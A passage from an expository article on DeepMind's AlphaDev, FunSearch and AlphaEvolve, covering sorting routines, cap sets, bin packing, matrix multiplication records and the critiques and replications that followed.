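- `cmov` copies a value only if the flag shows a certain result, such as "less than".

The third instruction lets a program sort without branches, which are points where it jumps to different code depending on the data. Processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong, which happens often when the numbers are in random order.

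### The assembly game

AlphaDev starts each game with an empty program and adds one instruction per move. The state of the game after t moves is

Sₜ = ⟨Pₜ, Zₜ⟩

Pₜ is the program so far, and Zₜ is the contents of memory and registers after that program runs on a set of test inputs. The researchers ruled out illegal or pointless moves, such as reading an empty register or making two comparisons in a row. They also fixed the order in which a program starts using new registers, because renaming registers doesn't change what it does.

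After each move, the system runs the program on the test inputs and compares the results with the correctly sorted sequences. The reward has one part for correctness and another for speed. For programs without branches, the speed part is a penalty for length, and for programs with branches it can be the measured running time. One wrong instruction can overwrite a number that the program still needs, so mistakes are harder to undo than in AlphaTensor's game, where a player can always reverse a bad move by subtracting its opposite.

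A finite set of tests can prove that these sorting programs are correct, whereas testing usually leaves some doubt. Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that the programs contain no constants and only copy and compare their inputs, so only the order of the values matters. One test per order is therefore enough. Counting ties, there are 13 possible orders for three numbers, 75 for four and 541 for five.

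Six numbers can come in 4,683 orders, enough to slow training considerably. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore used the zero-one principle, a classic theorem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of operations that each put two values in order. A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every other sequence. The principle does not hold for all assembly code, and the paper's supplement gives a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-digit sequence of zeros and ones but not 4, 3, 2, 1. The team proved that the principle does hold if conditional moves obey certain restrictions, which reduced the number of tests for six numbers to 64.

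AlphaDev's neural network uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read the program and a simpler network to read the registers and memory. It combines their outputs to predict a policy and a value, which guide a tree search as in AlphaZero. It makes separate value predictions for correctness and running time. Timing a program is slow and noisy, but because AlphaDev could predict running time, it needed to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. For the final comparisons, the team timed programs on 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the measurements, on the assumption that interference nearly always makes a run slower.

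### Sorting three numbers with one instruction fewer

The standard sorting network for three numbers A, B and C has three steps:

1. Put B and C in order. Call the smaller one *low* and the larger one *high*.
2. Put A and *high* in order. The larger is the largest of all three numbers. Call the smaller one *m*.
3. Put *m* and *low* in order, which gives the smallest and the middle number.

Each step takes four instructions: a `mov` to copy a value before it is overwritten, a `cmp`, and two `cmov`s. Loading the numbers from memory takes three more instructions and storing them again takes another three, for a total of 18. AlphaDev found a program with 17 instructions.

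The missing instruction is the `mov` in step 3, which in the standard program copies *m* into the register that will hold the smallest number. AlphaDev's program leaves the original A in that register. The table shows both programs running on the input 9, 5, 2.

| Stage | Standard program | AlphaDev's program |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | low = 2, high = 5 | low = 2, high = 5 |
| After step 2 | m = 5, largest = 9 | m = 5, largest = 9 |
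| Register for the smallest number, before the last comparison | 5 (a copy of m) | 9 (still A) |
| After step 3 | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 |

The 9 is harmless, though it looks like a mistake. If A is greater than *low*, then *low* is the smallest number and the program writes it over whatever the register holds. If A is not greater than *low*, it is not greater than *high* either, so *m* equals A and the copy would have changed nothing.

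Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move and describe it as computing min(A, B) in place of min(A, B, C), which is safe because the first step has already ensured that B ≤ C. Justine Tunney (2023), a programmer who wrote about the result that June, says more simply that the `mov` is sometimes unnecessary. According to Ullrich and Hack, an ordinary compiler would not have removed it, because doing so takes reasoning about minimums and maximums. Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compare the discovery to move 37, a famous surprise move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, but the comparison seems generous because the discovery removes only one redundant copy instruction.

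AlphaDev found a similar saving, the copy move, in the sorting network for eight numbers. Earlier steps guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so the program can compute max(B, min(A, C)) instead of the standard max(B, min(A, C, D)).

### Instruction counts and running times

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev's programs with the best human-designed ones they knew of. The variable-length routines, such as "up to 4", must handle any sequence up to the given length, so they need branches.

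| Routine | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Exactly 4 | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

The variable-length routines contain the more interesting ideas. The benchmark for up to four numbers checks the length, then calls a separate routine for two, three or four. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three, then checks for a fourth. If there is one, a simplified routine puts it in its place.

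Shorter programs with branches aren't reliably faster. Among the timed programs for sorting up to five numbers, longer ones tended to be quicker (a correlation of −0.68 between length and running time). When AlphaDev optimised measured time directly, its variable-length routines beat the benchmarks by 4–6%, a much smaller margin than the difference in instruction counts would imply. On a programming-contest problem, its program had 29 instructions to the human solution's 13, but ran faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

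The team translated the routines for three, four and five numbers into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the standard library of the LLVM compiler project. A news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation dates the submission to January 2022 and the acceptance to two months later, more than a year before the paper appeared. Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for five elements and about 1.7% for more than 250,000. The full results vary more than that. These are the changes in running time on an Intel Skylake processor:

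| Length of list | 32-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55.2% | −60.7% |
| 4 | −63.9% | −69.2% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | +2.1% |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | −1.0% | +1.2% |

Sorting long lists of floating-point numbers became slightly slower on this chip but faster on the ARM and AMD processors that the team also tested. The 1.7% figure matches the result for 32-bit integers on ARM.

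The row for four numbers shows that AlphaDev saved no instructions compared with the human-designed network, yet the library's routine became almost three times as fast. Most of the gain on short lists must therefore have come from replacing the library's old code with branchless code, a technique that programmers already knew. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branchless code and the swap move, but readers could easily mistake the headline figure of 70% for the value of AlphaDev's discoveries alone. Still, the library did get faster, and nobody had changed these routines in over a decade.

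Later tests in larger programs also gave uneven results. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) used the routines as the last stage of quicksort. With routines for every length from three to eight, quicksort ran about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 elements, with smaller gains on longer lists. With routines for only lengths three to five, or only six to eight, the gain on random lists was negligible.

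DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to problems other than sorting. AlphaDev found a routine for decoding numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers data format that was about three times as fast as the human benchmark for single values. It also found a faster hash function, which turns a piece of data into a short code so that a program can look it up quickly. Mankowitz and Michi report a 30% gain for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released the function in Abseil, its open-source C++ library. A hash function is harder to evaluate than a sort, because it should rarely give two inputs the same code and an evaluator can check this only on samples.

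### Random edits to a correct program

Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S to compare with AlphaDev. It uses stochastic search, an established way of optimising short programs. It makes random edits to a single program, such as changing an instruction or swapping two, and usually accepts an edit that lowers a score combining errors and length. The team tuned AlphaDev-S for sorting and gave it at least as much computing time as AlphaDev.

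The stochastic search's random edits never produced a correct sort from an empty program. When the search started from a standard sorting network, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five numbers in less time. AlphaDev found faster variable-length routines, even when the stochastic search started from a nearly optimal program. For these routines, AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while the stochastic search examined up to 31 trillion.

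The comparison supports the claim that AlphaDev can learn to sort from scratch, but that ability has limited practical value when good sorting programs already exist. Flip graphs had a similar advantage over AlphaTensor because they also start from a correct algorithm and alter it.

### GPT-4 and the redundant instruction

Shortly after the paper appeared, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted on Twitter that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, had found the same saving when prompted. If a general model could do this in one conversation, the specialised system might seem unnecessary.

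The demonstration is weak evidence for that conclusion. DeepMind's code had been public since early 2022, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the model may have seen the answer in training. Even if it hadn't, the person writing the prompt knew that a shorter program existed and which code to ask about. Picking out one redundant line among a dozen or so is much easier than discovering that experts have overlooked one, or writing the program from scratch. Still, the result suggests that a general model could already reason usefully about assembly code without training designed for sorting. A fair test would have given it code that nobody knew how to improve and an evaluator to check its suggestions.

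### Shorter programs and exhaustive search

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives one program with 14 instructions and another with 15. The first saves instructions by using a loop. The second has no branches, but turns the comparison results into an index and looks up each number's destination in a small table. Both use instructions that AlphaDev appears not to have had, so the original claim needs to be qualified more than retracted.

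Neri's other result counts more strongly against AlphaDev's program. Neri's straightforward C++ routine compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, yet AlphaDev's program took 6–29% longer in Neri's tests. Neri thinks others have probably written the same routine before. Ullrich and Hack found that AlphaDev's program was slightly faster than Neri's when each was timed alone, but slower inside quicksort and merge sort.

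Ullrich and Hack, of Saarland University, wrote the most thorough reply. Their method searches programs systematically, without a neural network. It runs each partial program on every possible ordering of the input at once and records what the registers hold. If two programs leave the same contents, it keeps only one, and it discards any program that has lost one of the numbers. It also works out in advance how many instructions each ordering needs on its own, and drops programs that can't finish within the limit. The fastest version also discards programs that have made less progress towards a sorted result than others of similar length, at the risk of losing some good solutions.

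| Numbers to sort | AlphaDev | AlphaDev-S, from a correct program | Ullrich and Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 5 | about 1,050 minutes | about 345 minutes | 11 minutes |

Ullrich and Hack ran their search on a notebook computer. They could not run AlphaDev, so they took the other times from DeepMind's reported results. But the hardware difference favours AlphaDev, which used Google's TPU chips.

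Ullrich and Hack's search can also prove that no shorter program exists, which AlphaDev cannot do. It confirmed that 17 instructions is the minimum for three numbers with `mov`, `cmp` and conditional moves, and found all 5,602 programs of that length, not counting those that differ only in which registers hold the output. (Ullrich and Hack leave out loads and stores, so their own count is 11.) For four numbers, a two-week exhaustive search showed that no program is shorter than the standard network under the same rules, so AlphaDev could not have improved on 28 instructions. They have no such proof for five numbers. Their length of about 33 corresponds to 43 with loads and stores, so AlphaDev's program with 42 may still be the shortest known.

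They had all the shortest programs for three numbers, so they could time every one. The slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest, although all had the same length. On their benchmark, AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds, the fastest took 5.8, and an ordinary C++ version without branches took 6.6. A C++ version with branches took 27.7, which again suggests that most of the speed-up comes from branchless code. When they changed the permitted instructions to include ones that compute minimums and maximums directly, their best program for three numbers took 4.6 milliseconds.

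Ullrich and Hack's work came after AlphaDev's, so they knew that shorter programs existed and roughly how long they would be. They also relied on pruning rules designed for sorting. In their tests, off-the-shelf constraint solvers, planning software and a standard stochastic search all failed to find programs that sort more than three numbers. Reaching five was an achievement for AlphaDev, but the later work makes it hard to argue that it required deep learning. The variable-length routines are a better argument for AlphaDev, since Ullrich and Hack's search handles only programs without branches.

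### What carried over from AlphaTensor

Like AlphaTensor, AlphaDev used a single-player game, AlphaZero's tree search and learning, an exact test of correctness and an optional reward for measured running time. It also kept most of AlphaZero's training settings.

AlphaDev needed new problem-specific parts, including the network's inputs, the moves, the rules for excluding pointless moves and the tests for correctness. It could not use AlphaTensor's changes of coordinates or synthetic demonstrations, because they depended on the mathematics of tensors.

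Even within sorting, AlphaDev needed further changes to handle six to eight numbers. The team replaced the transformer with a network that represents the program as a graph, used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, and supplied correct but inefficient programs as examples. This variant saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. As with AlphaTensor, experts had to redesign parts of the system for each extension.

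Assembly code also becomes less practical as programs grow. Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged this in 2023 and said they were exploring ways to optimise algorithms directly in C++, which would be more useful to developers. AlphaEvolve later served that aim by using a language model to edit production code.

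## FunSearch and the turn to language models (2023)

In December 2023, DeepMind announced FunSearch, a system that searches for algorithms by repeatedly prompting an existing language model to rewrite one short function. It runs each new version and keeps those that score well, without training a network on the problem. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on established open problems made with a language model.

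DeepMind had several reasons to move on from AlphaTensor's approach. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a review of FunSearch, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) quotes Bernardino Romera-Paredes, who worked on both systems: "AlphaTensor is great at matrix multiplication, but basically nothing else." Alhussein Fawzi told Davis that the team had first tried using reinforcement learning to search for the mathematical objects directly in the new problems, but it didn't scale to large sizes. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on science, says in *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that engineers would rather have code they can read. A trained network might schedule jobs in a data centre well, but engineers can't debug it when something breaks.

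Researchers had combined language models with evolution before FunSearch. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2022 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues, and later work that used the combination to design neural networks and solve puzzles. FunSearch worked at a much larger scale. According to *QUBE* (2024), other methods of this kind typically generated fewer than 10,000 programs per search, while FunSearch generated about 2.5 million.

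### A program with one function left open

To use FunSearch, a researcher writes a short program with three parts: an evaluator that scores solutions, a fixed skeleton that builds them, and a function that the skeleton calls, usually to rank the available choices. FunSearch rewrites only this function. The first version can be trivial, such as one that ranks every choice equally.

The search then repeats these steps:

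1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring those that are shorter and score higher.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, names them `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and adds the first line of an unwritten `priority_v2`.
3. The language model writes the rest of `priority_v2`.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and scores the output. FunSearch discards functions that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and stores the others.

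The database is divided into separate populations called islands, and both functions in a prompt come from the same island. Periodically, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of a leading program from one of the remaining islands. This arrangement preserves different approaches for a while, making the search less likely to settle on one mediocre idea.

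The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code, which anyone could use through Google's cloud service. DeepMind didn't fine-tune it for any of the problems, and the search method also stayed the same. For each new problem, researchers had to write only a skeleton and an evaluator, about a page of Python, rather than redesign a network or game.

### Cap sets

The main test was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Addition is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of such lists in which no three add up to zero in every position. Geometrically, the lists are points and no three lie on a line. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be for a given n.

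For n = 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap sets contain four of them, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

FunSearch's skeleton builds a cap set greedily. It sorts all the points by priority and adds each in order unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. Suppose the priority of a point is minus the number of 2s it contains. The four points above have priority 0, so the skeleton adds them first. It then tries (0,2) and rejects it because (0,0) + (0,1) + (0,2) is zero, and it rejects the other four points for similar reasons.

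This simple function gives a largest possible set for n = 2, but not for larger n. It always selects the 2ⁿ points without any 2s, which gives 8 points for n = 3, where 9 are possible, and 256 for n = 8. A better function has to rank the points in a less obvious way. Even a bad function yields a valid cap set, because the skeleton enforces the rule. Omar Fawzi's *FUNSEARCH* (2026) gives this as one reason for the design.

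Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. FunSearch matched the best known sizes for n = 3 to 7, and for n = 8 it found a cap set with 512 points, compared with the earlier record of 496. Eight dimensions contain 6,561 points, too many for an exhaustive search over sets. The earlier record combined cap sets from lower dimensions, a technique that nobody had built into FunSearch. The winning function is a few dozen lines long and checks, among other things, whether a point's entries match at equal distances from the two ends of the list. The researchers studied the function and worked out an explicit description of the set as four groups of 128 points.

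### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians care more about how the size of the largest cap set grows as n increases. For large n, it is roughly Cⁿ, where C is a constant called the capacity. C lies between 2 and 3, and a 2017 proof shows that it is at most 2.756. Mathematicians can raise the lower bound by finding an admissible set, a finite collection of lists that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones in arbitrarily high dimensions.

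FunSearch first found a 12-dimensional admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team and co-author of the 2017 proof, then noticed that the function treated the twelve positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. The team restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. The much smaller search space let FunSearch find sets in 15 and 24 dimensions, which raised the bound to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. The 24-dimensional set has 237,984 members, and the function that generates it is a few lines long.

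Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, but acknowledge that it is still far from the upper bound. *X-evolve* (2025), which also uses a language model to evolve programs, has since raised the lower bound to 2.2203.

Davis considers the exchange with Ellenberg the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg nearly all the credit. He also argues that the exchange depended on readable code and could not have happened with an opaque system, such as one based on deep reinforcement learning. That seems too strong, since researchers had already turned AlphaTensor's solutions for skew-symmetric matrices into a general theorem. AlphaTensor's output was readable even though its network was opaque. Still, such patterns are easier to spot in a short program than in a list of 237,984 entries.

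Simpler searches had matched much of what AlphaTensor and AlphaDev achieved, so it matters whether they could also match FunSearch. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a test of FunSearch against a leading SAT solver on five admissible-set problems of increasing size. The team ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, the solver solved only the smallest problem, while FunSearch solved four. With constraints a mathematician had devised by hand, the solver solved three. FunSearch solved all five once it could use the symmetry.

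### Packing bins

FunSearch's other main test was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin with enough room. In FunSearch, the evolved function scores each bin, and the skeleton puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from best fit.

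The researchers evolved one rule on generated problems of the same size as those in OR1, the smallest of four public test sets, then tested it on all four. They evolved another on problems with 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real scheduling workloads, and tested it on problems with up to 100,000 items. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum, which online methods generally can't reach.

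| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

Several of the evolved rules use the tightest bin only if the item fills it almost completely, and otherwise choose a roomier one. Suppose an item of size 5 arrives when one bin has 6 units of space left and another has 10. Best fit chooses the first bin and leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. The evolved rules would tend to choose the second and leave a more useful gap of 5.

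These results were easier to reproduce than the cap set record, and all ten runs on the Weibull problems beat both standard rules. The discovered rules also worked on much larger problems than those used in the search. But the Weibull tests used items from the same distribution as the search, so they don't show how the rules would perform on a different mix of sizes. First fit and best fit are general-purpose rules, and Davis could not establish whether they were the strongest available alternatives.

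### Two million programs

FunSearch generated about two million programs in its search for the 15-dimensional admissible set. According to an estimate in the supplement, repeating such an experiment would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers, cost $800–$1,400 and use 250–500 kWh of electricity.

Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem reached the best result, 512 points. If those runs cost about as much as the admissible-set experiments, each success cost roughly $28,000–$49,000.

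### Why larger models did not help

DeepMind chose a fast model over a slower one that wrote better code, because the search needed so many samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported that the results were not very sensitive to the choice of model, provided that it had seen enough code in training. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) later put this more strongly, in a table comparing FunSearch with its successor, where the entry for FunSearch is "small LLMs used; no benefit from larger".

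The original paper offers only limited evidence for this. On the 15-dimensional problem, Codey found the complete set in two of five runs. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never found it but still improved on the earlier lower bound for the capacity.

Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide fuller evidence in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025). They rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians and tried seven newer models. They ran each model eight times on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, with a much smaller budget than DeepMind's.

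| Model | Average of the eight runs | Best run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| codestral-mamba | 390 | 448 | $0.50 |
| gpt4o | 388 | 397 | $20 |
| mistral-tiny | 387 | 448 | $0.80 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 382 | 396 | $8 |
| llama-3.3-70b-instruct | 375 | 392 | $0.88 |
| deepseek-chat | 368 | 394 | $3 |
| gemini-2.0-flash | 348 | 379 | $0.50 |

The most expensive model cost 40 times as much per run as the cheapest ones and did no better than one of them. It came first on a problem about avoiding isosceles triangles in a grid but did poorly on one about prime numbers. Ellenberg and colleagues conclude that cost and effectiveness have little correlation. Price is only a rough guide to a model's ability, but with price differences this large, it would be surprising if general ability mattered much. Repeating short runs was more effective than using long ones. With gemini-2.0-flash, eight short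 cap set runs costing $4 in total produced a set of 379 points, while the better of two long runs, at $25 each, reached 370.

The language model still contributed a great deal. When DeepMind replaced it with a program that made random edits from a hand-designed list, the search was still at least 240 members short of the complete 15-dimensional set after more than 50 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained, FunSearch's best run on the same problem began 1,161 members short and was 468 short after 840 calls to the model. The random edits needed more than a million programs to come within 800 members of the complete set. FunSearch therefore needed a model that could write plausible code, but beyond that, general capability was not the limiting factor.

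The prompt helps explain this. It contains two short functions, and the model must write a third like them. It omits the skeleton, the scores and any account of what earlier attempts got wrong, so a stronger model has little more to work with. AlphaEvolve supplies much more context and does benefit from stronger models.

### Davis's criticism and the replies

Davis goes further, arguing that if DeepMind replaced Codey with an AI of superhuman mathematical ability, FunSearch would give it no chance to use that ability, because nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. This is slightly overstated, since a comment inside the priority function in DeepMind's published example mentions adding an element "to the cap set", and Ellenberg and colleagues explain that such comments go into the prompt. Still, a model that recognised the problem could respond only by writing another priority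 function.

Davis concludes from this that FunSearch's success indicates nothing about the model's mathematical knowledge or reasoning, and calls the method "one of the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics. The first conclusion is close to DeepMind's view. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model uses little context about the problem and is best seen as a source of varied, valid programs with occasional interesting ideas. They also found that confining the model to one function improved the results. They think this focuses it on the critical part and leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes elsewhere in the program.

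Davis was also surprised by the simplicity of the skeleton, which ranks every point before choosing any. He suggested trying a function that picks each point based on those already chosen. Ellenberg and colleagues later tried this on the isosceles triangle problem and got worse results. They also found that small changes to the skeleton mattered a lot. When the skeleton removed points from a full grid instead of adding them to an empty one, the evolved functions did worse on average than random choices.

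The prediction about the method's prospects has held up less well. FunSearch had solved only four kinds of problem when Davis reviewed it, and it was reasonable to ask whether there would be others. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Davis accepts that later results give "a clear positive answer", but remains sceptical about the importance of the mathematics. FunSearch was nonetheless narrow. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that it works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress and a skeleton with one part left open. They excluded theorem proving because they saw no way to score an unfinished proof informatively enough. Kohli names the skeleton as the main limitation, since a researcher had to decide the algorithm's form in advance.

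## AlphaEvolve and evolutionary search with Gemini (2025)

On 14 May 2025, DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that can rewrite a whole file of code instead of one short function. It keeps FunSearch's cycle of prompting a language model, running what it writes and building on the best results. The language models are now versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family, and the prompts can describe the problem in detail. DeepMind used the same system on tensor decompositions, open problems in geometry and analysis, and the scheduling software in Google's data centres, with a new evaluator for each.

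### What the user supplies

The user has to write an evaluator and a starting program. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. For many mathematical problems it is very simple. If the goal is to find a large network with a certain property, for example, the evaluator runs the candidate to get a network, checks whether the network has the property and returns its size.

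The starting program must be complete, but it can be crude, with functions that only return constants. Special comments mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The fixed code serves the same role as FunSearch's skeleton, but users can leave most of the program open to change. They can also add background to the prompt, such as equations, advice or research papers.

The user also decides whether the evolving program should produce the solution itself, a function that constructs the solution (as in FunSearch), or a search program that looks for a solution within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that construction functions work better for highly symmetric solutions, because the code for these tends to be short, and that search programs work better for less symmetric ones.

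### One cycle of the search

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. One cycle has six steps:

1. The harness draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs and their scores, the user's background material and instructions for proposing changes. In the example, an earlier program classifies 79.6% of images correctly and the parent classifies 86.2%.
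3. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro replies with a set of edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent's code and gives its replacement. In the example, the model enlarges the network and adds a standard technique that discourages large weights.
4. The harness makes the replacements, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator scores the child in stages. A small test catches faulty code cheaply, and the child moves on to harder tests only if it does well on the easier ones.
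6. The harness stores the child in the database with its scores and output, so that later prompts can include it.

Flash is faster and generates most of the ideas, while the more capable Pro occasionally produces a better one. AlphaEvolve runs many cycles at once, prioritising the number of ideas tested within a computing budget over the speed of any single cycle. The database combines FunSearch's islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidates of many different kinds instead of only the best overall.

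AlphaEvolve can optionally use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program into an evaluator, such as simplicity, and to write instructions for later prompts. These instructions evolve in their own database. Users can also optimise several measures at once, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when only one measure matters. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, so the prompts contain more varied examples.

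### How it differs from FunSearch

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code evolved | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Evaluation of one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
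| Stronger language models | No benefit | Better results |
| Prompt | Previous solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Measures optimised | One | Several |

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis calls the drop from millions of samples to thousands remarkable and asks for an explanation. The drop probably occurred partly because much of the work has moved from the language model to the evaluator. When the model writes a search program, one sample can lead to a search through millions of candidates. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single program. The total computation may therefore have fallen by much less than the number of samples.

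Davis also doubts the claim about programming languages, having found no experiments outside Python. This seems to be an oversight, because the AlphaEvolve paper describes edits to a chip design written in Verilog, a hardware language, and to code generated by a compiler. A more persuasive complaint is that AlphaEvolve has many settings, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell how much skill and trial and error went into choosing them. In DeepMind's own tests, replacing the mixture of Gemini models with a single small one made the matrix multiplication results worse.

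### Evolving a program that finds decompositions

AlphaTensor's neural network chose the terms of a decomposition one at a time. AlphaEvolve's language models instead rewrote a numerical search program, and that program found the decompositions.

A 4×4 scheme with 48 multiplications has 48 terms, each made of three lists of 16 numbers, so such a program has to find 2,304 numbers. It starts from random values, adds up the terms and measures how far the total is from the correct tensor. It then adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. Developers train neural networks in the same way.

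This approach often fails. The search can get stuck at an error above zero, or arrive at awkward decimals that are only approximately right. The error can also shrink towards zero while some of the numbers grow without limit, as Kaporin (2024) describes in *Отыскание комплекснозначных решений уравнений Брента сведением к нелинейной задаче наименьших квадратов*. In that case the program is approaching an approximate identity, which is useful for bounding ω but doesn't give an exact scheme.

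DeepMind's starting program was a standard version of this search that used the common optimiser Adam. The evaluator ran each evolved version on a set of matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it recorded the fewest multiplications found and the share of starting points that reached that number. The share can reward gradual progress because it changes in smaller steps than the number of multiplications, which must be whole. The evaluator rounded every number to the nearest integer or half-integer to guarantee exact results.

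The program that found the 48-multiplication scheme emerged after 15 rounds of changes. It differed from the starting program in several ways:

- It added random noise to the numbers and to the adjustments, which helps the search leave dead ends.
- It penalised values far from integers and half-integers, with a penalty that was zero at first and grew during the run.
- It penalised large values, which should help it avoid the trap that Kaporin describes.
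- It used a soft limit on the size of the numbers, which tightened and loosened in cycles.
- It sometimes replaced values at random, which the code calls "hallucination".

Novikov and colleagues call these changes highly non-trivial. Specialists in numerical optimisation would recognise most of the individual tricks, so the main achievement was finding a combination that works. People also made some important choices. The starting program already used complex numbers (numbers that can include i, the square root of −1), as the published comparison of the two programs shows. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

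### Fourteen records and two misses

DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the best known number of multiplications for 38, used fewer for 14 and used more for 2. The table shows ten of the 54 sizes, with the exponent each of AlphaEvolve's schemes would give if applied recursively.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 2.854 |
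| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 (complex) | 2.805 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 (complex) | 2.792 |
| 4×4 by 4×5 | 62 | 61 | 2.814 |
| 4×4 by 4×8 | 98 | 96 (complex) | 2.822 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 | 2.816 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 | 2.826 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 | 2.818 |

The evolved programs often ran out of memory on a single chip for matrix sizes beyond 5×5. Another group found a 90-multiplication scheme for 4×5 by 5×6 matrices at about the same time.

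As with AlphaTensor, the 4×4 result drew the most attention. With six levels of recursion, the new scheme multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices using 12.2 billion multiplications, about 12% fewer than the 13.8 billion Strassen's scheme needs. However, Kaporin cites an older small scheme with a lower exponent, 2.774. It is Smirnov's scheme for multiplying 3×3 by 3×6 matrices, which uses 40 multiplications. AlphaEvolve matched that count but did not improve on it.

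### Whether 48 was new

Novikov and colleagues write that finding a scheme with fewer than 49 multiplications had been an open problem for 56 years in every number system of characteristic 0, which include the rational, real and complex numbers. Critics soon pointed to methods from the 1960s and 1970s that use 48 or fewer. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, lists these methods and explains why they don't solve the open problem.

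Winograd's method from 1968 relies on a simple identity. To combine a row (a₁, a₂) with a column (b₁, b₂), it computes

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

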